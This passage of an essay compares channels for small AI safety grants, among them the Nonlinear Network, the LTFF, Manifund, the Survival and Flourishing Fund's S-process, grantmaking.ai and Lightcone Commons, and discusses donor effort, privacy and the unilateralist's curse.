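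No donor is known to have withdrawn publicly. This is weak evidence that none did, because most donors were anonymous and could leave by ignoring the next email. Nonlinear complained that it had lost invitations to events because of the rumours. According to the outside critic, the Centre for Effective Altruism was not inviting it to present at conferences even before Pace began his investigation. The lost invitations probably hurt the network, which depends on meeting donors and being recommended to them. Writing a reply with a 200-page appendix must also have taken a lot of the small team's time in the autumn of 2023, when it might have been preparing another round.

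The network could plausibly have stopped for other reasons. Nonlinear had called it an experiment, so it may not have been meant to last, although the talk that Foresight Institute summarised covered future rounds, which suggests that more than one was planned. Manifund's regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants, which both began in 2023, gave small projects other places to apply. Small grant programmes also often close because the people running them get busy or interested in something else. Lightspeed had no comparable scandal, but according to the directory it has been inactive since its 2023 round, in which it paid out $8 million. By early 2025 there was also a newer alternative, Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, which planned about two rounds a year and asked donors for roughly two to ten hours per round.

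The directory also lists two other Nonlinear schemes as closed, the Superlinear prizes and a programme of grants for people raising awareness of AI risk or campaigning for a pause in AI development. So Nonlinear seems to have stopped giving out money in general, which would fit either donors losing trust or the founders wanting to work on something else. The accusations probably made the network harder to run and may have made it close sooner. But if there was a round in 2024, the accusations did not end the network immediately, and nobody at Nonlinear is known to have explained why the rounds stopped.

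## Other channels for small AI safety grants

Someone who applied to the Nonlinear Network in the spring of 2023 could also apply to the LTFF and, by that summer, to Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, which were both new. The LTFF has since closed, and Lightspeed has shown no recent activity. In July 2026, a platform opened that works much like the network did but has far more funding. The table compares these channels and a few others.

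| Channel | Who holds the money | Who decides | Who sees the application | Time to an answer | Are grants public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear Network (2023) | Each donor | Each donor | Donors whom Nonlinear let in | No reply promised | Up to each donor |
| LTFF (2017–2026) | The fund | Fund managers | Fund managers, and other funders if the applicant agreed | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 | Mostly |
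| Transformative AI Fund (from August 2026) | The fund | Fund staff | Fund staff | Six to eight weeks, currently longer | Promised, none yet by 1 November |
| Manifund (from 2023) | Manifund, for donors and regrantors | Regrantors and individual donors | Anyone | Sometimes days | Yes |
| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | Funders | Funders, advised by about five evaluators | Evaluators and funders | About two months | Yes |
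| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026 main round) | Funders | Funders, advised by twelve evaluators | Evaluators and funders | Over five months | Yes |
| grantmaking.ai (2026) | One donor, with Manifund paying out | Three named reviewers and some commenters | Anyone, apart from private details | About two weeks after the priority deadline | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons (from July 2026) | Each funder | Each funder, directly or through evaluators | Everyone with a role on the platform | About two months after the deadline | If a funder or evaluator chooses |

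### Leaving the choice to grantmakers

Donors to the LTFF left all the grantmaking to the fund's managers. The LTFF's payout report, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, covers January 2022 to April 2023, when the Nonlinear Network opened. The fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants over that period, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. Nonlinear was therefore somewhat too optimistic when it told applicants that the LTFF accepted more than half.

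The fund then shrank. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders, lists 20 LTFF grants worth $1.2 million in 2025, down from between 100 and 200 a year until 2024. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Caleb Parikh, the departing head of the fund, wrote that he and his colleagues were stopping because other funders had begun making many small grants and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. He also wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, for instance to individuals or companies, created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time he had adjusted which grants he would consider, to suit the charity.

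A charity that pools donors' money has to answer for every grant, which gives it a reason to avoid unusual ones. In the Nonlinear Network, the donor who made an unusual grant bore the risk.

EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, opened the Transformative AI Fund in the LTFF's place and gave it about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million. The new fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. EA Funds argues that most individual donors achieve more through a fund, though it concedes that some well-connected donors may do better alone. It says donors acting alone tend to hear about projects with good publicity, which need the money least. They have also seen too few applications to compare, and each of them bears nearly the full cost of vetting and payments. The network helped with the first problem but did little about the other two.

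Applicants post their proposals publicly on Manifund, and donors can choose which to fund or leave the choice to a regrantor. From the start of 2026 to 1 November, Manifund moved about $7 million to roughly 167 projects. Regrantors often give their reasons in public. For example, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and posted his opinion of the people running it.

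*Regranting in 2026* reviews some of Manifund's early grants, including $335,000 that three regrantors gave Apollo Research in late 2023. Apollo tests AI models for scheming and has since grown from eight people to about forty. Manifund admits this case is less exciting than some others because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The regrantors were early, but they didn't do what Woods expected more evaluators to do, which was to find projects that the large funders had missed.

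BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, is probably now the busiest channel for very small grants, though it only began making grants at scale in 2026. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made 1,181 rapid grants for AI safety and biosecurity by 1 November, averaging about $3,000. The form takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. It has also taken over Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers, which averaged about $59,000, with a decision in 12 days. Speed was the emergency fund's main attraction in 2022, and applicants can now get it from an ordinary programme.

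### Combining several evaluators' judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a procedure called the S-process, in which a few wealthy funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, take advice from several evaluators. SFF has no grant money of its own.

Each evaluator estimates how valuable an extra dollar would be to a project at every grant size. For example, the first $50,000 might pay a researcher's salary and be worth much more than the next $50,000, which might only buy faster computers. Software then simulates how the evaluator would spend a budget, giving each dollar to the project where the evaluator values it most. Funders similarly specify how much they value having each evaluator allocate an extra dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the evaluators discuss the results and update the simulation until their last meeting, and in at least one round the funders could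 make final adjustments.

The S-process gives each evaluator a share of a funder's money to allocate, rather than averaging their scores. If a funder passes $200,000 through each of five evaluators, a project that one loves and the other four ignore can still get money from the first one's share. This preserves much of what Woods wanted from having many donors. But the other four can argue against the choice first, and a funder who agrees with them can move the money.

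Lightspeed Grants, announced in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), offered something similar to people who wanted a quick decision. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened the programme about two months after the network opened. Tallinn was the main funder, and Lightcone thought people could fill in the application form in one to two hours. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, but the directory of funders lists $8 million as paid out. Some grants may have fallen through, or the directory may be wrong.

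SFF itself now mostly makes large grants. Its main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, an average of about $549,000. Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of this, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is funding the rest. Applications closed on 22 April and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, a long wait for anyone without savings.

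Applicants who need money quickly can ask SFF for a speculation grant. About 40 people can approve these grants outside the main timetable, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The grants are also the usual way into the main round, and over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. An applicant therefore usually has to convince one person quickly before several others review the project at length.

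### One application, several funders

Other funders have also tried to spare applicants from writing the same proposal several times. Austin Chen of Manifund has proposed that funders share one application. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on AI governance lets applicants share their materials with more than 20 other philanthropists. The LTFF asked applicants for permission to pass on their proposals, and in 2026 it sent Lightcone Commons nearly all the proposals it had permission to share. There is no sign that any of them took the idea from Nonlinear, and it is simple enough that they may have had it independently.

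grantmaking.ai is a public version. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, brought the team together and paid for a first round of $1 million in July 2026, while Manifund handled the payments. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), the round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applications were mostly public, although people could keep sensitive details private. The three reviewers were Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who had given more than $1.5 million of his own money to charity. The team also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. Applicants had to report any money they received elsewhere during the round, and grantees had to publish brief updates every quarter.

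The round drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them, at an average of $30,303 each. Manifund reports that the organisers screened out 143 applications and that reviewers endorsed 91. If all 33 funded projects were among those 91, then 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the same average would have cost nearly $1.8 million more.

This is some of the best available evidence on whether good small projects go unfunded, though it comes three years after the network. It isn't conclusive, because a reviewer can endorse a project without thinking it better than other uses of the money, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, such as through Lightcone Commons, which imported applications from grantmaking.ai. Someone apparently from the team also wrote under the announcement that there seemed to be plenty of money but few great applicants. The team published a retrospective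 in August but hasn't announced a second round.

Lightcone Commons is the channel most similar to the Nonlinear Network. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, announced it in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). An applicant fills in one form with four required sections, and every funder on the platform can read it. The funders keep their own money and decide separately, as Nonlinear's donors did. They can pick projects themselves or follow one or more of the platform's evaluators, who include Scott Alexander and Parikh.

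The main addition is a rule for sharing costs. Suppose one funder is giving away $300,000 in a round and another $100,000. Both like the same project, but the first would stop funding it once it had $100,000 in total, and the second once it had $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second pays the remaining $50,000.

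This helps with the worry that donors will leave a project to others who they know have seen it. Lightcone Commons describes the same problem in charity generally, where "everyone wants to be last" because waiting leaves more money for other things. With automatic splitting, a funder can back a popular project without paying for all of it. A funder who expects others to pay can still leave the project off the list, but funders can normally see one another's priorities and respond to changes before the round closes. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

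Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November 2026 the platform's estimate was about $45 million, some 90 times what the emergency fund's donors had given. By mid-November the platform had announced that the grants were decided and had published a report on them. One recipient, Manifold Markets, said the funders had collectively granted it $275,000.

Most of Lightcone Commons' money doesn't come from the kind of donor Nonlinear recruited. The tentative list at launch had eight funders, including Tallinn, who offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz, who offered about $5 million. Only two of the eight were giving less than $1 million. Lightcone Commons shows that a pooled application can attract a lot of money when a few large funders join, but it gives little evidence of whether 50 people who earn to give could do the same.

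### Privacy, effort and minimum sums

Applicants usually have to choose between reaching more funders and keeping their plans private. On Manifund and grantmaking.ai, strangers can help fund a proposal, but competitors can also read it. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that funders and evaluators may show an application to outsiders for advice and may say publicly that someone applied. It suggests leaving out highly sensitive details and inviting evaluators to ask for them. The Nonlinear Network showed applications to fewer people, but applicants had to trust Nonlinear to choose those people.

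A pooled fund is a better choice for someone whose project would suffer from publicity. The Transformative AI Fund plans to leave such grants out of its public database and count them only in its totals. The LTFF allowed something similar. In the period covered by its payout report, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to report on their grants publicly.

Donors differ mostly in how much time they have. Giving to a pooled fund takes almost no time. Habryka suggests that a funder new to Lightcone Commons spend about ten hours deciding which evaluators to trust, or 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves. Someone who earns to give already has a demanding job, so many of the network's donors probably spent much less than 50 hours and had no paid evaluators to consult.

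Lightcone Commons also wants funders who might well give at least $50,000 in a round. It normally charges 5% on top of the grants, of which the evaluators get 2%. Someone with $5,000 to give can use Manifund or donate to the Transformative AI Fund. Nonlinear announced no minimum, so its network was more open to small donors than Lightcone Commons, its closest successor.

### When one yes is enough

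If donors decide separately, a harmful project needs only one of them to fund it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, the project might be research that mostly helps companies build dangerous systems faster, or a campaign that turns the public against the whole cause. A fund's managers can reject such a project on behalf of all its donors, but in the network one donor could still pay for it after 49 others had refused.

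If each of n donors independently has a probability p of funding a project, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

If each donor has a 2% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is 45% with 30 donors and 64% with 50. So a project that nearly every donor would turn down could have better than even odds of getting money. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance that a donor says yes, and one who did might not cover the whole budget.

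The same formula supports Woods's case for having many evaluators. If each donor has a 10% chance of funding a good project, a project with 30 potential donors has a 96% chance of being funded. Her case is strong for most small grants, where the worst likely result is wasted money. It is much weaker for projects that could do lasting damage, and the network had not announced a way to treat those differently.

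The formula also assumes that donors don't influence one another. If 30 donors talk and end up following five people whose judgement they respect, there are only five independent decisions. This herding lowers the harmful project's chance of being funded from 45% to about 10%, but it also lowers the good project's chance from 96% to 41%.

Sharing specific information works better than copying decisions. If one donor knows that a project would publish something dangerous and tells the others, p might fall from 2% to 0.5% for that project and stay the same for the rest. With 30 donors, the harmful project's chance of being funded would drop to 14%. The emergency fund's donors could have exchanged warnings like this on Slack, but the network's donors apparently could not.

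Public comments on grantmaking.ai can spread warnings, but they can also cause herding. A reader of the announcement worried that the first few comments or well-known names would sway reviewers, and suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. The reader's suggestion seems right because it would keep the first judgements independent and still let a reviewer with relevant knowledge warn the others.

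Lightcone Commons lets funders and evaluators criticise a project but not block someone else's grant. Habryka thinks that people with very different views should be able to argue and still share costs where they agree. He keeps the right to refuse to process a payment through Lightcone's charity or company, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly.

SFF was more restrictive in 2026. Manifund reports that the company running SFF's rounds did not go ahead with some of the grants its evaluators had recommended, and that the company's chief executive admitted the process had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It also invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. These opinions aren't binding, so the organisations can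 warn the funders about a project, but none of them can veto it.
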